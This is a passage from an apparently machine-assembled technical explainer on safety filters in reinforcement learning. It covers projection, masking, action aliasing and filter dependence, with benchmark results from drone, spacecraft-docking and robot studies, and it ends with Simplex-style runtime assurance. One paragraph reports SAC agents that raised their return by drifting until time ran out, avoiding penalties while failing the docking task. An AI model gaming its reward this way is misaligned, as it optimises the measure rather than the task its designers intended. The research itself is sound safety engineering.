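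Training in simulation can weaken both effects. A simulator can start an episode anywhere, including on square 6 or near the end of a long task, so the agent does not have to cross ground that may be unsafe or survive all the earlier steps to get there. With a physical robot this is often impossible, and a crash may end the whole training programme rather than one episode.

All these comparisons assume that an agent learns as well from overridden actions as from its own, which is not true of every algorithm.

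## How does overriding actions distort what an agent learns?

A learning algorithm normally stores each step as a state, an action, a reward and the next state. When a filter overrides the agent, the stored action can be either the one the agent proposed or the one the machine executed. This choice doesn't affect safety during training, but it can determine whether the agent learns its task.

### What goes into the training record

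Suppose an agent sends motor commands between −5 and 5, and in the current state only commands from −1 to 1 are safe. The agent proposes 5, the filter projects this to 1, and the environment returns a reward of 7. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways to record this step. The penalty in this example is a tenth of the squared correction, or 0.1 × (5 − 1)² = 1.6.

| Record | Action stored | Reward stored |
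|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | 5 | 7 |
| Proposed action with penalty | 5 | 5.4 |
| Executed action | 1 | 7 |
| Both | 5, and separately 1 | 5.4, and separately 7 |

Storing the proposed action treats the filter as part of the environment, as Oh and colleagues' theorem does. The record correctly describes what happens when the agent proposes 5. This approach suits on-policy algorithms, which assume that the stored actions came from the current policy, and Q-learning can use it without changes.

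Storing the executed action accurately records what the motor did, but it breaks the on-policy assumption. If a policy outputs commands around 3 with a standard deviation of 0.5, it would output a command of 1 or less about once in 30,000 steps. With the filter on, practically every record contains a 1. An on-policy algorithm then updates the policy as if it had sampled an extremely unlikely action thousands of times in a row.

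Recording the executed action works better for off-policy algorithms. They can still learn the wrong values, because the data contains no command above 1 and the algorithm has to estimate the value of 5 without having seen it tried. If that estimate is too high, the agent keeps proposing 5, the filter keeps replacing it with 1, and the new data corrects only the estimate for 1.

In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) avoided such guesses when training teams of robots. They used implicit Q-learning, an algorithm that evaluates only actions in the stored data, and fit the policy to the executed actions that turned out best. But the filter had also kept near-collisions out of the data, so they had to generate such states artificially and train the policy to copy the filter's response to them.

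Masking mostly avoids the choice between learning from the proposed action and learning from the executed one, because the two are the same when the agent picks from a short list of permitted actions. Q-learning needs one adjustment, which is to consider only permitted actions when it estimates the next state's value.

### How each method changes the actions tried

An untrained agent might propose commands evenly across the range from −5 to 5, so 80% of its proposals are unsafe. Projection then executes exactly −1 on 40% of steps, exactly 1 on another 40%, and values in between on the remaining 20%. A fallback that always sends 0 executes 0 on 80% of steps. Replacing each unsafe proposal with a random safe command spreads the executed commands evenly between −1 and 1.

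Krasowski and colleagues' version of masking for continuous actions also spreads proposed actions evenly across the safe range, because it shrinks the full range to fit. A proposal of 5 becomes 1 and a proposal of 2.5 becomes 0.5. But the method works only if the safe range has the same centre as the full one. If commands from −1 to 3 were safe, it could use only those from −1 to 1, which adds a safety margin that the other methods don't need.

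The methods differ again once the agent has developed a preference. If it always proposes 3, projection always executes 1 and masking always executes 0.6, while random replacement still samples from the whole safe range. Random replacement therefore encourages exploration, but the agent can repeat a good action only if it proposes a safe one itself.

Projection concentrates experience at the edge of the safe states as well as the safe actions. In the corridor example, the smallest sufficient correction was to slow by about 0.2 metres per second squared, which uses up almost all of the robot's 8 spare centimetres and leaves nearly full braking as the only safe action at the next step. Krasowski and colleagues saw this in their experiments, where a few unsafe proposals in a row quickly left the agent with very little choice. Small numerical errors at the edge also made some of the filter's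 optimisation problems unsolvable, so the researchers still needed a fallback.

Ordinary projection replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, which may not be a good one. *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters* (2026) points out that this method ignores the effect on long-term performance. Suppose a robot proposes an action of 5 to pass an obstacle on the right. The filter changes it to 1, the nearest safe action, and the robot creeps along the obstacle. An action of −1, also safe, would have taken it quickly round the left. Choosing the most valuable safe action instead can in theory give the best policy, but the optimisation is generally nonconvex, so a search can settle on an action that is only better than those close to it.

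### Action aliasing

If the limit is 1, projection changes proposed actions of 1.2 and 5 to 1, so both lead to the same reward and next state. This is called *action aliasing*, and it matters because many algorithms for continuous actions improve a policy in small steps. They train one network, the *actor*, to choose actions and another, the *critic*, to estimate the return that follows each action. They then shift the actor's output in the direction that increases the critic's estimate.

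If the critic is accurate and learns from proposed actions, it gives the same estimate for every command above 1, because the filter reduces them all to 1. The gradient there is zero, so an agent that proposes 5 gets no signal to change. If 1 is the best safe command, the agent loses no return while the filter is on. But if 0.4 would earn more, the agent keeps earning only the return for 1.

An agent that controls several motors may still improve some of its commands. Suppose two motors each have a limit of 1. If the agent proposes (5, 0.3), the filter changes it to (1, 0.3), and the agent can still learn to adjust the second command. If it proposes (5, 4), the filter changes it to (1, 1). Small changes to either command then have no effect on the filtered action, so the agent has no slope to learn from.

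A penalty on the squared correction restores the slope. For a proposal u above the limit of 1, the penalty is w(u − 1)², where the designer chooses the weight w, and its slope is 2w(u − 1). With w = 0.1, the slope is 0.04 at u = 1.2 and 0.8 at u = 5, so the push towards the safe range is 20 times as strong for the worse proposal. The push weakens near the limit, but by then the agent's random exploration regularly produces safe commands, and the ordinary reward can guide the agent from there to 0.4.

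A constant penalty for every intervention would be less informative, because 1.2 and 5 would again earn the same reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) reports that in earlier experiments, agents trained with proportional penalties often outperformed those trained with constant penalties or none.

In principle, a correction penalty does not lower the best achievable return, since an agent that proposes the best safe action itself is never penalized. In practice, the penalty can push the agent away from the limit. If the best command is 1, right at the limit, and exploration adds random noise, an agent aiming at 1 exceeds the limit on about half its steps. It may then learn to aim at 0.9, which adds an extra safety margin but gives a lower reward.

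Aliasing can stop learning. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with a filter that used an approximate model of the machine. In 4 of 10 runs, the critic became flat and training stalled. Penalizing corrections removed the problem, but training the critic on executed actions did not.

### A benchmark of the three methods

Krasowski and colleagues compared masking, replacement and projection on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and holding a quadrotor steady in a vertical plane. All three methods used the same safe set, so most of the differences between them come from how they intervene. The researchers trained agents with five learning algorithms, using ten random seeds for each, for 60,000 steps on the pendulum and 200,000 on the quadrotor. No filtered agent broke the safety rule.

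On the quadrotor, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones performed best on average when the algorithms stored proposed actions. The table shows results for four of the algorithms after training. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is on-policy, while TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient) is off-policy, like SAC. Each entry gives the average reward, where closer to zero is better, followed by the intervention rate.

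| Filter and record | PPO, continuous actions | PPO, discrete actions | TD3 | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection, proposed | −0.31 (47%) | −0.34 (46%) | −0.25 (26%) | −0.20 (52%) |
| Projection, executed | −0.44 (68%) | −0.44 (74%) | −0.21 (28%) | −0.19 (49%) |
| Projection, penalty | −0.33 (44%) | −0.24 (2%) | −0.22 (26%) | −0.19 (49%) |
| Replacement, proposed | −0.39 (23%) | −0.13 (2%) | −0.19 (12%) | −0.15 (5%) |
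| Replacement, executed | −0.43 (86%) | −0.42 (82%) | −0.18 (7%) | −0.15 (5%) |
| Replacement, penalty | −0.28 (10%) | −0.11 (0%) | −0.21 (13%) | −0.15 (5%) |

Storing executed actions made PPO worse with both filters, and the filter had to intervene on 68% to 86% of steps. The same choice made little difference to the off-policy algorithms, though it helped them slightly when the filter used projection. The pendulum results were similar. Continuous PPO with projection earned −0.06 when it stored proposed actions and −1.14 when it stored executed ones.

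On the quadrotor, masking was the best method for TD3, which earned −0.16, but continuous PPO earned only −0.43 with it. The fifth algorithm, a deep Q-network that chooses from a list of actions, did well with almost every filter.

Krasowski and colleagues report that a lower intervention rate often went with a higher reward. For discrete PPO with projection, for example, the penalty cut interventions from 46% of steps to 2% and raised the reward from −0.34 to −0.24. The link is weaker across algorithms. SAC with projection earned a higher reward than continuous PPO, even though the filter overrode SAC on about half of all steps and PPO on 10%.

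On average across the five algorithms, agents with the penalty earned the most reward and needed the fewest interventions during training, even though the penalty was constant. They also earned more than the average unfiltered agent, but this is weak evidence about how much the filter reduces performance, because several unfiltered agents had learned badly. In the tests after training, unfiltered TD3, SAC and continuous PPO had violation rates of 94% to 96% and rewards between −0.86 and −0.90. Unfiltered discrete PPO had no violations and a reward of −0.11, the same as the best filtered version.

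### Filter in the environment or in the policy

Designers who use projection can also build the filter into the policy. The algorithm then treats the projected command as the agent's own action and calculates how changing the proposal would change that command. Markgraf and colleagues compared this arrangement with the usual one, in which the filter is part of the environment.

They proved that the best achievable return is the same in both arrangements. The proof assumes that the safe actions in each state form a convex set, so that every proposal has exactly one nearest safe action. Any policy in one arrangement then has a counterpart in the other that executes the same actions with the same probabilities.

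For some algorithms, the two arrangements do not differ even during training. One is A2C (advantage actor-critic), an on-policy algorithm whose critic estimates the value of states, not of individual actions. Markgraf and colleagues proved that A2C's updates are identical under both arrangements if training starts from the same networks. A2C still suffers from aliasing, because proposals of 1.2 and 5 get equal credit.

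In algorithms such as TD3, whose policy outputs a single action without randomness, putting the filter in the environment makes the critic flat outside the safe range. If the filter is part of the policy instead, the critic evaluates only safe actions and stays informative, but the policy can still receive no gradient. Moving the proposal from 5 to 4.9 leaves the executed command at 1, so the derivative of the command with respect to the proposal is zero. The update multiplies the critic's slope by this derivative, so it is also zero. Researchers call this the *zero-gradient problem*.

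The second problem, the zero derivative, is harder to escape than the flat critic. The critic is flat only if its estimates are accurate, and a real neural network's errors usually leave some slope that can move the policy. The zero derivative follows from the geometry of projection, so it is present regardless of how accurate the critic is.

When the filter is in the policy, adding a penalty to the reward cannot fix the zero derivative. Designers can instead train the policy directly to reduce the squared distance between its proposal and the projected action. This *distance loss* covers only the current step and can bring a proposal to the edge of the safe range but no further. Markgraf and colleagues' alternative is a *penalty critic*, a second critic that estimates the total future penalty for each proposal. Because this estimate includes later corrections, it can also move the policy's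 proposals into the interior of the safe range.

### Results before and after the remedies

Markgraf and colleagues tested TD3 and A2C on four tasks. The first two were again balancing a pendulum and balancing a quadrotor. In the third, a point-like robot had to reach a goal with an obstacle always in the way. In the fourth, an agent ran a battery and heat pump to keep a building comfortable at low cost. The researchers trained each version seven times. The table gives TD3's average returns, using the best of four penalty weights for each remedy.

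| Task | Filter in environment | With penalty | Filter in policy | With distance loss | With penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, putting the filter in the policy gave much lower returns on every task except the pendulum. Several of these runs failed to converge, which fits the theory that the zero-gradient problem is more harmful than a flat critic. With a remedy, putting the filter in the policy did as well or better. The remedied versions had a small advantage, though, because there were four weights to choose from for each. Training with the filter in the policy also took about 4 to 12 times as long.

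The penalty was less reliable than in the earlier benchmark. It helped TD3 on the quadrotor, where the best penalty weight reduced the filter's interventions from about 194 per episode to 46. On the pendulum, the filter already intervened only about once in 100 episodes without the penalty, and adding the penalty lowered the return from −11.5 to between −13.2 and −45.5, depending on the weight.

In the building, a weight of 1 eliminated interventions, but the return fell from −16.1 to −23.1. The agent had probably learned to avoid limits it would have done better to approach.

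For A2C, the best penalty weight raised the return from −177 to −25 on the pendulum, from −66 to −50 on the quadrotor, and slightly in the building. Increasing the weight from 0.5 to 2 on the pendulum brought the return back down to −156. In the navigation task, every weight made A2C worse. At a weight of 2, the return fell from −19 to −56 and the filter intervened about 100 times per episode instead of 57. Markgraf and colleagues attribute the poor results on this task to the difficulty of balancing the goal against safety and to A2C already performing well without a remedy.

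### Which losses come from the learning method

These experiments can separate some of the return lost in learning from the return lost to the rule and the margin. In each of Markgraf and colleagues' tasks, every version of the agent faced the same rule and filter, so the best possible return was the same for all of them. Apart from sampling error, that return must be at least as high as the most successful version's average. If another version earned less than that average, the difference was lost in learning.

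By this measure, A2C without a remedy lost at least 170 points on the pendulum, where the same algorithm with a distance loss earned −7. TD3 with an unmodified filter in the policy lost at least 24 points on the quadrotor, 14 in the building and 32 in the navigation task, where plain A2C did best. These figures are rough because returns varied widely between runs and test episodes. Even so, it would be a serious mistake to blame the safety rule for the whole difference between one of these agents and an unfiltered one.

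The same reasoning applies to projection and replacement in Krasowski and colleagues' benchmark. Both let the agent take any action the filter verified as safe, so their best possible returns are equal and the differences in the table come from learning. Continuous masking is an exception because its centred range can exclude safe actions, which can lower the best possible return.

The method cannot explain the rest of the shortfall. The best quadrotor agent scored −42.8. A better algorithm might score higher with the same filter, or the filter might already prevent any higher score. In the two balancing tasks, the rule itself probably lowers the score only slightly, because the agent's target state lies inside the safe set. In the navigation task, the direct route is always blocked, so part of the remaining loss must come from the rule, but no experiment on learning methods can show how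 much.

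## What happens when a filter is added after training, or taken away?

Engineers may add a filter to a policy that someone else has already trained, or they may train a policy with a filter in simulation and leave the filter out of the finished robot because it is too slow to run on board. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy given a filter only in operation may never learn to act safely, while one trained with a filter may come to rely on it.

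### A drone whose path leaves the permitted area

*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) measured both effects on a simulated Crazyflie, a palm-sized quadrotor. Fifty times a second, its predictive filter searches for a plan of motor commands for the next 0.4 seconds. The plan must keep the drone within its limits despite modelling errors and end in a region where a simple controller can keep it safe. During training, the filter chooses the plan whose first command is closest to the policy's proposal, and executes only that command before searching again.

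The drone had five seconds to fly a figure-eight four metres wide. At each of the 250 steps it received a reward of exp(−2e²), where e is its distance in metres from where it should have been, so perfect tracking would give a total of 250. The position limits were 5% smaller than the figure-eight, so the drone could not follow the path exactly without breaking them. It also had to keep its speed in each direction below 2 metres per second.

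Every agent was trained with PPO, using five random seeds, and tested on flights from 100 starting states that the filter had certified as safe. The agents trained with the filter differed from the ordinary ones in three ways. The filter overrode their unsafe commands, they received a penalty proportional to the squared size of each correction, and their training episodes began only from states the filter could keep safe. The last column shows how sharply the executed commands changed from step to step when the filter was on.

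| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Change in commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 |
| No filter, 0.1 penalty per violation | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 |

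Adding the filter to the ordinary policy lowered its return by 21.9 points. Under the same filter, the best policy trained with it had a return 13.9 points higher than the ordinary policy's, so at least that much of the loss was avoidable. The other 8 points combine the losses caused by the rule and the margin with any difference in how well the two agents had learned.

By a rough calculation, the rule itself should lower the score for the whole flight by only somewhere between 5 and 10 points. At the tips of the figure-eight, the position limit keeps the drone 10 centimetres from the target, and a step at that distance still earns 0.98. The speed limit has a larger effect. If the target moves from side to side as a sine wave, it reaches 2.5 metres per second in the middle. A drone that gets slightly ahead before the fast stretch and falls slightly behind after it can stay within about 20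 centimetres of the target, and a step at 20 centimetres earns 0.92.

These figures are imprecise because returns varied by 14 to 17 points (one standard deviation) across seeds and starting states. An unfiltered drone can also earn more than 222.1, since an agent penalized only 0.01 per violation earned 229.0 without the filter.

### How much of the gain comes from the filter

The 13.9-point loss may not be due to mismatch alone, because the two agents also started their training episodes from different states. *Improving Safety Filter Integration for Enhanced Reinforcement Learning in Robotics*, a later summary by Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, lists the return for every combination of the three changes. The filter was on in all of these tests.

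| Change to training | Any starting state | Safe starting states only |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 200.2 | 213.3 |
| Penalty for corrections | 210.0 | 210.9 |
| Filter overrides commands | 206.1 | 211.3 |
| Both | 208.6 | 214.1 |

An agent that started from safe states but never had a command overridden in training earned 213.3, almost as much as the agent with all three changes. On average across the table, safe starting states added 6.2 points, the penalty added 3.2 and overriding commands added 1.4.

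Starting states matter so much because a drone can be inside its limits and still be certain to leave them, for example when it is near the edge and flying outwards at full speed. The ordinary agents' training episodes could begin in such states. The episodes continued after a violation because stopping early prevented them from learning the task. The ordinary agents broke a limit on 82.8% of their training steps, so they spent much of their training in situations that the tests never included.

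These are two of the practices that Hamilton and colleagues had criticised two years earlier as unfair to ordinary agents. The drone study reported both, and its table lets readers correct for the difference in starting states. When all agents start in safe states, the mismatch lowers return by around 1 point, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

### Chattering

Mismatch did make the drone fly clearly less smoothly. The agent that had only the safe starting states earned 213.3, but its commands changed more sharply than any other agent's, with a score of 23.4 against 7.5 for the agent with all three changes. The cause was chattering, the rapid switching between policy and filter seen earlier in the corridor robot.

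Penalizing corrections reduced chattering more than overriding commands did. With safe starting states, an agent that was penalized for corrections but executed its own commands in training scored 6.1, while one whose commands were overridden without a penalty scored 10.9. Agents penalized for violations instead of corrections also flew smoothly. Without a penalty, nothing in training discourages a policy from pushing against a limit.

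Engineers can also reduce chattering without retraining the policy. An ordinary predictive filter makes the smallest correction it can at the current step, even if it will need a much larger one a moment later. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues describe a version that predicts the policy's proposals over several steps and minimises the weighted sum of the corrections, so it starts to turn a drone earlier and more gently. On real Crazyflie drones following a path that left the permitted area, this reduced the width of the oscillation from 16.3 to 3.6 centimetres. Looking ten steps ahead cut the change in commands by 80% and the size of the corrections by over 30%.

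### Learning speed and computing time

Agents with the overriding and the safe starting states needed a tenth as many steps as ordinary agents to reach 80% of their final return, and 40% as many to pass a return of 200. But each training step took 11.6 milliseconds for the agent with all three changes, compared with 2.3 for the ordinary one, because the computer had to solve the filter's optimisation problem every time. In computing time, the filtered agents therefore took about half as long as ordinary agents to reach the 80% mark, but about twice as long to pass 200.

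Which measure matters depends on where the agent trains. In a more detailed simulation that included the drone's onboard software, an ordinary step took 14.4 milliseconds and the filter added 2. The real Crazyflie received 25 commands a second, so each training step on it would take 40 milliseconds of flying however fast the computer was, and the number of steps would matter most. The filter also kept violations to 0.22% of training steps. Some remained because Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues let the filter exceed the limits, with a penalty, when it could find no other solution.

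### The same test on a real drone

The researchers trained the policies in simulation and then flew each one five times on the real Crazyflie with the filter active. The task was a flat figure-eight, flown twice in 15 seconds, with a maximum return of 375. The ordinary policy earned 263.5 and the policy trained with the filter earned 316.1, or 20% more.

The advantage was larger than in simulation, where it was 7%. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues suggest that the real drone's filter was more cautious because its model was less accurate, which put the ordinary policy in a less familiar situation. But a policy trained with a penalty of 1 per violation, which had not run with the filter before its first flight, earned 311.7. The penalty alone therefore recovered 48 of the 53 points.

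This filter was not absolute either, because it allowed only for modelling errors up to three standard deviations above the average. The largest recorded error was about 2.5 times that allowance, and covering it would have required a correspondingly wider safety margin.

### Taking the filter away

Removing the filter from the simulated drone had a much larger effect than adding it. With a penalty weight of 1, the return fell from 214.1 to 31.2. The policy had learned which proposals led to good results after correction, and without the filter the drone executed those proposals uncorrected.

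A penalty weight of 10 removed this dependence in the average return, which was 210.7 with or without the filter. But the standard deviation rose from 14 to 50 without the filter, so some flights must have gone badly wrong. Every policy in the study, including those with the heaviest penalties, broke its limits at least sometimes when it flew without the filter, and a designer who looked only at the average return would have missed this.

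Hamilton and colleagues ran a larger study of agents' dependence on filters. They trained 880 agents, using ten random seeds for each of 88 combinations of task, learning algorithm, filter and training method. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions.

In the docking tasks, the spacecraft starts 100 to 150 metres from its target and has to get within 20 metres at less than 0.2 metres per second. Arriving any faster counts as a crash. The safety rule is a speed limit that falls from 0.51 metres per second at 150 metres to 0.24 at 20 metres.

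The filters differed in how they intervened and how they determined whether a state was safe. Simplex filters leave the policy alone until the last moment, then switch to a fallback controller. Active set-invariance filters make the smallest correction that satisfies a barrier condition, and usually begin to act sooner. Some filters of each type used a safe set specified in advance, and others simulated the fallback controller to check whether a state was safe.

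The table shows the percentage of successful dockings in two dimensions for agents trained with PPO. Each entry gives the rate with the filter on, then the rate with it off.

| Filter design | No filter, no penalty | No filter, penalty for violations | Filter, no penalty | Filter, penalty for interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex, safe set given | 60 → 47 | 67 → 68 | 85 → 83 | 88 → 89 |
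| Smallest correction, safe set given | 61 → 37 | 68 → 69 | 96 → 23 | 93 → 80 |
| Simplex, fallback simulated | 73 → 27 | 91 → 93 | 92 → 34 | 73 → 46 |
| Smallest correction, fallback simulated | 49 → 20 | 78 → 76 | 96 → 19 | 95 → 77 |

Three of the four filter designs produced strong dependence when there was no penalty. With the simulated simplex design, for example, success fell from 92% to 34% without the filter. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents sometimes become dependent, that on-policy agents do so more often, and that the outcome depends partly on the random seed.

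A drop of this kind does not prove that training with the filter did any harm. The ordinary agents in the same row were trained without a filter, and they succeeded only 27% of the time when tested without one. Neither group had learned to stay slow without help. Agents that were penalized for violations had learned this, and they docked about as often with the filter as without it.

The results in the table are also noisy. The filter's design can't affect agents trained and tested without a filter, so their success rates should be the same in all four rows. Instead they range from 20% to 47% without a penalty and from 68% to 93% with one. A difference of 25 points between two designs could easily be chance, even with ten seeds.

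### Late or early intervention

Hamilton and colleagues recommend the simplex filter with a given safe set. They reason that intervening only at the last moment lets the agent explore more and collect more varied data, whereas constant small corrections produce many near-identical examples. Agents trained with this filter kept their skill when it was removed, with success rates of 83% and 89%. Agents trained with the other simplex filter did much worse, at 34% and 46%, so late intervention cannot be the whole explanation.

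The recommendation also depends on judging agents without the filter. The ranking changes if the filter stays on, with agents trained behind a smallest-correction filter docking in 93% to 96% of tests, compared with 73% to 92% for those trained behind a simplex filter.

In the three-dimensional docking task, the smallest-correction filter with a simulated fallback overrode the agent on every step. Agents trained with a penalty for violations docked 80% of the time without this filter and 3% of the time with it. Agents trained with the filter in place also docked only 3% of the time. The filter left almost no useful behaviour to learn, so the loss came from the filter itself and not from adding it after training.

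### Reward design

The most consistent training method across the 880 agents penalized violations and used no filter. Hamilton and colleagues therefore rate a well-designed reward above safe exploration. If violations during training are unacceptable, they recommend using a filter and penalizing the agent each time the filter intervenes.

In the experiments with SAC, a penalty for violations sometimes raised the agents' return while making them less successful at the task. No group of SAC agents succeeded in more than 6% of tests in two-dimensional docking. With the simplex filter and a given safe set, the penalty raised the average return from −12.5 to −0.7, but success fell from 1.7% to 0.3%. The agents had mostly learned to avoid penalties by drifting around until time ran out. The environment's designers had tuned the reward for PPO, so these runs are weak evidence about whether SAC suits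 training with a filter.

### Why the two studies give different advice

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues advise training with the filter and never removing it, while Hamilton and colleagues got their best results from agents that trained without one. Most of the disagreement comes from the teams' different deployment plans. The drone in the first study would always fly with its filter, so its dependence on the filter did not matter, whereas the spacecraft agents in the second had to operate without one.

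The two studies give similar results when the filter is on. On the drone, training with the filter and a penalty beat training with only a penalty by 2% in simulation and 1% in real flights. In two-dimensional docking, the filter-trained agents averaged 87% across the four designs, against 76% for the others, and were ahead in three of the four. Both studies suggest a modest benefit from training with the filter and a larger one from penalising unsafe behaviour in some form.

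Adding a filter late hurt one policy and helped the other because their tasks differed. The drone earned its reward by following a path that broke the limits, so the filter conflicted with the reward. The spacecraft had to arrive slowly to dock, and the filter slowed it down. The filter raised the success rate of ordinary spacecraft agents in all four rows of the table.

However, adding a filter after training does not always help, even when its rule agrees with the goal. In Wu and colleagues' robot game, breaking a rule lost the match, yet adding a filter to trained policies often made them lose more. Opponents could take advantage each time the filter interrupted a policy.

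### Filters on finished robot policies

More recent work has added filters to large policies that were already trained and would be impractical to retrain for each new safety rule. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) added a filter to policies that control robot arms from camera images and written instructions. The filter used an exact simulator to look ahead. It improved safety by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points in all eight combinations of policy and benchmark. For one of these policies, task success changed by −2.8, −2.9 and +2.8 points on three benchmarks. The rise is weak evidence about the filter's effect on task success, because the policy rarely succeeded on two of that benchmark's three tasks even without the filter, so its success rate had little room to fall.

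How a filter intervenes can matter more than the fact that it was added after training. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) studied diffusion policies, which learn from human demonstrations and plan a short series of movements at a time. Its filter slows a robot arm when a person is near but keeps it on the planned path. Real robots succeeded about 80% of the time both with and without this filter. In simulation, the success rate was 51% higher than with a control barrier function, which pushes the arm off its path. That push can leave the arm in positions the demonstrations didn't cover, where a policy trained only on them hasn't learned what to do. Slowing down avoids this problem, but it would not help a drone that has to keep moving.

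### Training a policy to work without its filter

Other researchers have tried to remove the filter after training without losing its benefits. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots to reach a goal among obstacles, using a barrier-function filter, a reward for proposing safe actions, or both. All the agents started from safe states, which removes the main difficulty in interpreting the drone study. The table gives success rates in 1,000 random test environments.

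| Training | With filter | Without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | – | 51.4% |
| Safety reward only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |

Here, a policy trained with the filter alone performed worse once the filter was removed than a policy trained without it. The safety reward prevented this. With the reward in place, adding the filter during training raised success without the filter by only 0.8 points, which could be chance, but the gain grew to 4.1 points when the robot's movements were made less predictable. The filter's more certain benefit was preventing violations during training. Yang and colleagues also used the combined method to train a humanoid robot, which then climbed stairs 30 centimetres high with no filter running.

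The method worked less well for teams. Gadipudi and colleagues applied it to groups of three simulated robots with realistic momentum, and without the filter the robots collided in 23% to 67% of episodes. With four obstacles, they also hardly ever reached their goals. The safety reward discourages approaching any obstacle, and every route through a crowded space passes near one.

Gadipudi and colleagues discarded the filter for practical reasons. With 20 robots, it took 16.9 milliseconds per step and needed every robot's position, while their learned policy took 0.6 milliseconds per robot and needed only local information. They trained the policy to copy the filter's response in artificial near-collisions. SAC trained with the filter alone collided in 98.3% of episodes once the filter was removed, while SAC with the copying step never collided.

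The full method, with local sensing, had no collisions in 1,800 episodes. In the hardest setting, 93.4% of its robots reached their goals. A version without the copying step got 99.9% of robots to their goals but had collisions in 8% of episodes. The learned policy accounts for little of the gap in robots reaching their goals, because the filter itself got only 95% of them there in those scenes.

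Even after 1,800 episodes without a collision, the true collision rate could be as high as about 0.17%, at the 95% confidence level. Gadipudi and colleagues also proved a limit on the collision probability for robots without momentum, but it holds only if the artificial training states cover the situations the robots will meet. When they trained with three robots and then tested with 16, 7% of episodes included a collision. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) makes the general point that the filter's guarantee applies to filtered actions, so a policy does not gain the guarantee by training behind the filter. A designer who needs an absolute guarantee has to leave the filter on or verify the policy separately.

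## What has runtime assurance cost in aircraft, spacecraft and machines?

Engineers have fitted filters to industrial plants, drones and fighter aircraft and left them on, usually calling them runtime assurance. They rarely compare the filtered machine with an unfiltered one, because few operators would let an unproven controller run a factory or an aircraft alone. Without a filter, operators would usually keep the old controller. Even if the filter often overrides the new controller, the two together can perform better than the old one.

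### The Simplex architecture

*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presented Simplex as a way to change control software while a plant is running. The paper describes a research department that found a way to improve a plant's yield and quality. The line manager refused to install it because the last change to the control code had stopped the process and cost thousands of dollars.

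The standard protection at the time was to run copies of the software on several computers and follow the majority. If engineers upgrade only a minority of the computers, the rest outvote the upgraded ones and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade the majority and the new software has a bug, the system fails.

Simplex lets the new controller issue quite different commands from the trusted one, as long as the plant stays within its safety limits. At first the new controller runs with its output monitored but unused, and it takes over once its output has settled. If it then breaks the limits, the trusted controller takes control back.

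Sha and colleagues demonstrated this with a computer balancing a pendulum. Audience members could rewrite the control software or insert bugs while it ran, and the report states that control performance could only improve. This is true relative to the trusted controller, but Simplex can still perform worse than a good new controller would on its own if it switches to the trusted one too early or for too long. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the same design to a semiconductor manufacturing process.

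### When to switch, and when to switch back

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) switches to the fallback if the next action would take the machine outside the *recoverable region*, the states from which the fallback can guarantee safety.

The simulated rover has a top speed of 0.8 metres per second, brakes at 1.6 metres per second squared and must stay at least 20 centimetres from any obstacle. It needs another 20 centimetres to stop from full speed, and the rule adds 1 centimetre for gaps between the sensors. At full speed, the fallback therefore takes over when the nearest obstacle would be less than 41 centimetres away.

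The rule creates a safety margin by ignoring the direction of the obstacle. A rover driving alongside a wall 30 centimetres away can go no faster than 0.54 metres per second, even if it never gets any closer. Phan and colleagues also describe a cruder rule. It shrinks the recoverable region by the furthest the machine might move in one step and rejects every action taken outside the smaller region, including those that steer away from danger.

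In the original Simplex, one rejected action could greatly reduce performance, because the advanced controller then stayed off until someone re-enabled it. Suppose the advanced controller has an action rejected about once an hour, at random. If it stays off after the first rejection, it will be in charge for only about 10% of a ten-hour shift on average. If the fallback instead takes a minute to recover and then returns control, the advanced controller will be in charge for 98% of the shift. A more cautious rule that rejected actions twice as often would reduce these figures to 5% and 97%. A cautious switching rule therefore sacrifices much less performance when the fallback returns control.

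*SOTER* (2018), a programming framework for robots, measured the effect of runtime assurance on a drone's performance. Its decision module switches from the advanced controller to the fallback if any possible command could lead to a collision within two checking periods, and switches back once no command could. The module makes no assumptions about the advanced controller, so it also guards against commands that the controller would never give.

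The drone took 10 seconds to fly a short course with the advanced controller alone, 24 with the fallback alone and 14 with the two combined. The combination was therefore 10 seconds faster than the fallback and 4 seconds slower than the advanced controller. The safety margin may not account for all of those 4 seconds, because the advanced controller could hit obstacles and even a perfect filter might have had to slow it down.

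In a further 104 hours of simulated flight, the advanced controllers were in charge more than 96% of the time. The drone crashed 34 times, and each time the decision module had switched to the fallback but the computer did not run it soon enough. The paper suggests that an operating system with guaranteed timing would prevent these crashes.

### Retraining the controller while the fallback drives

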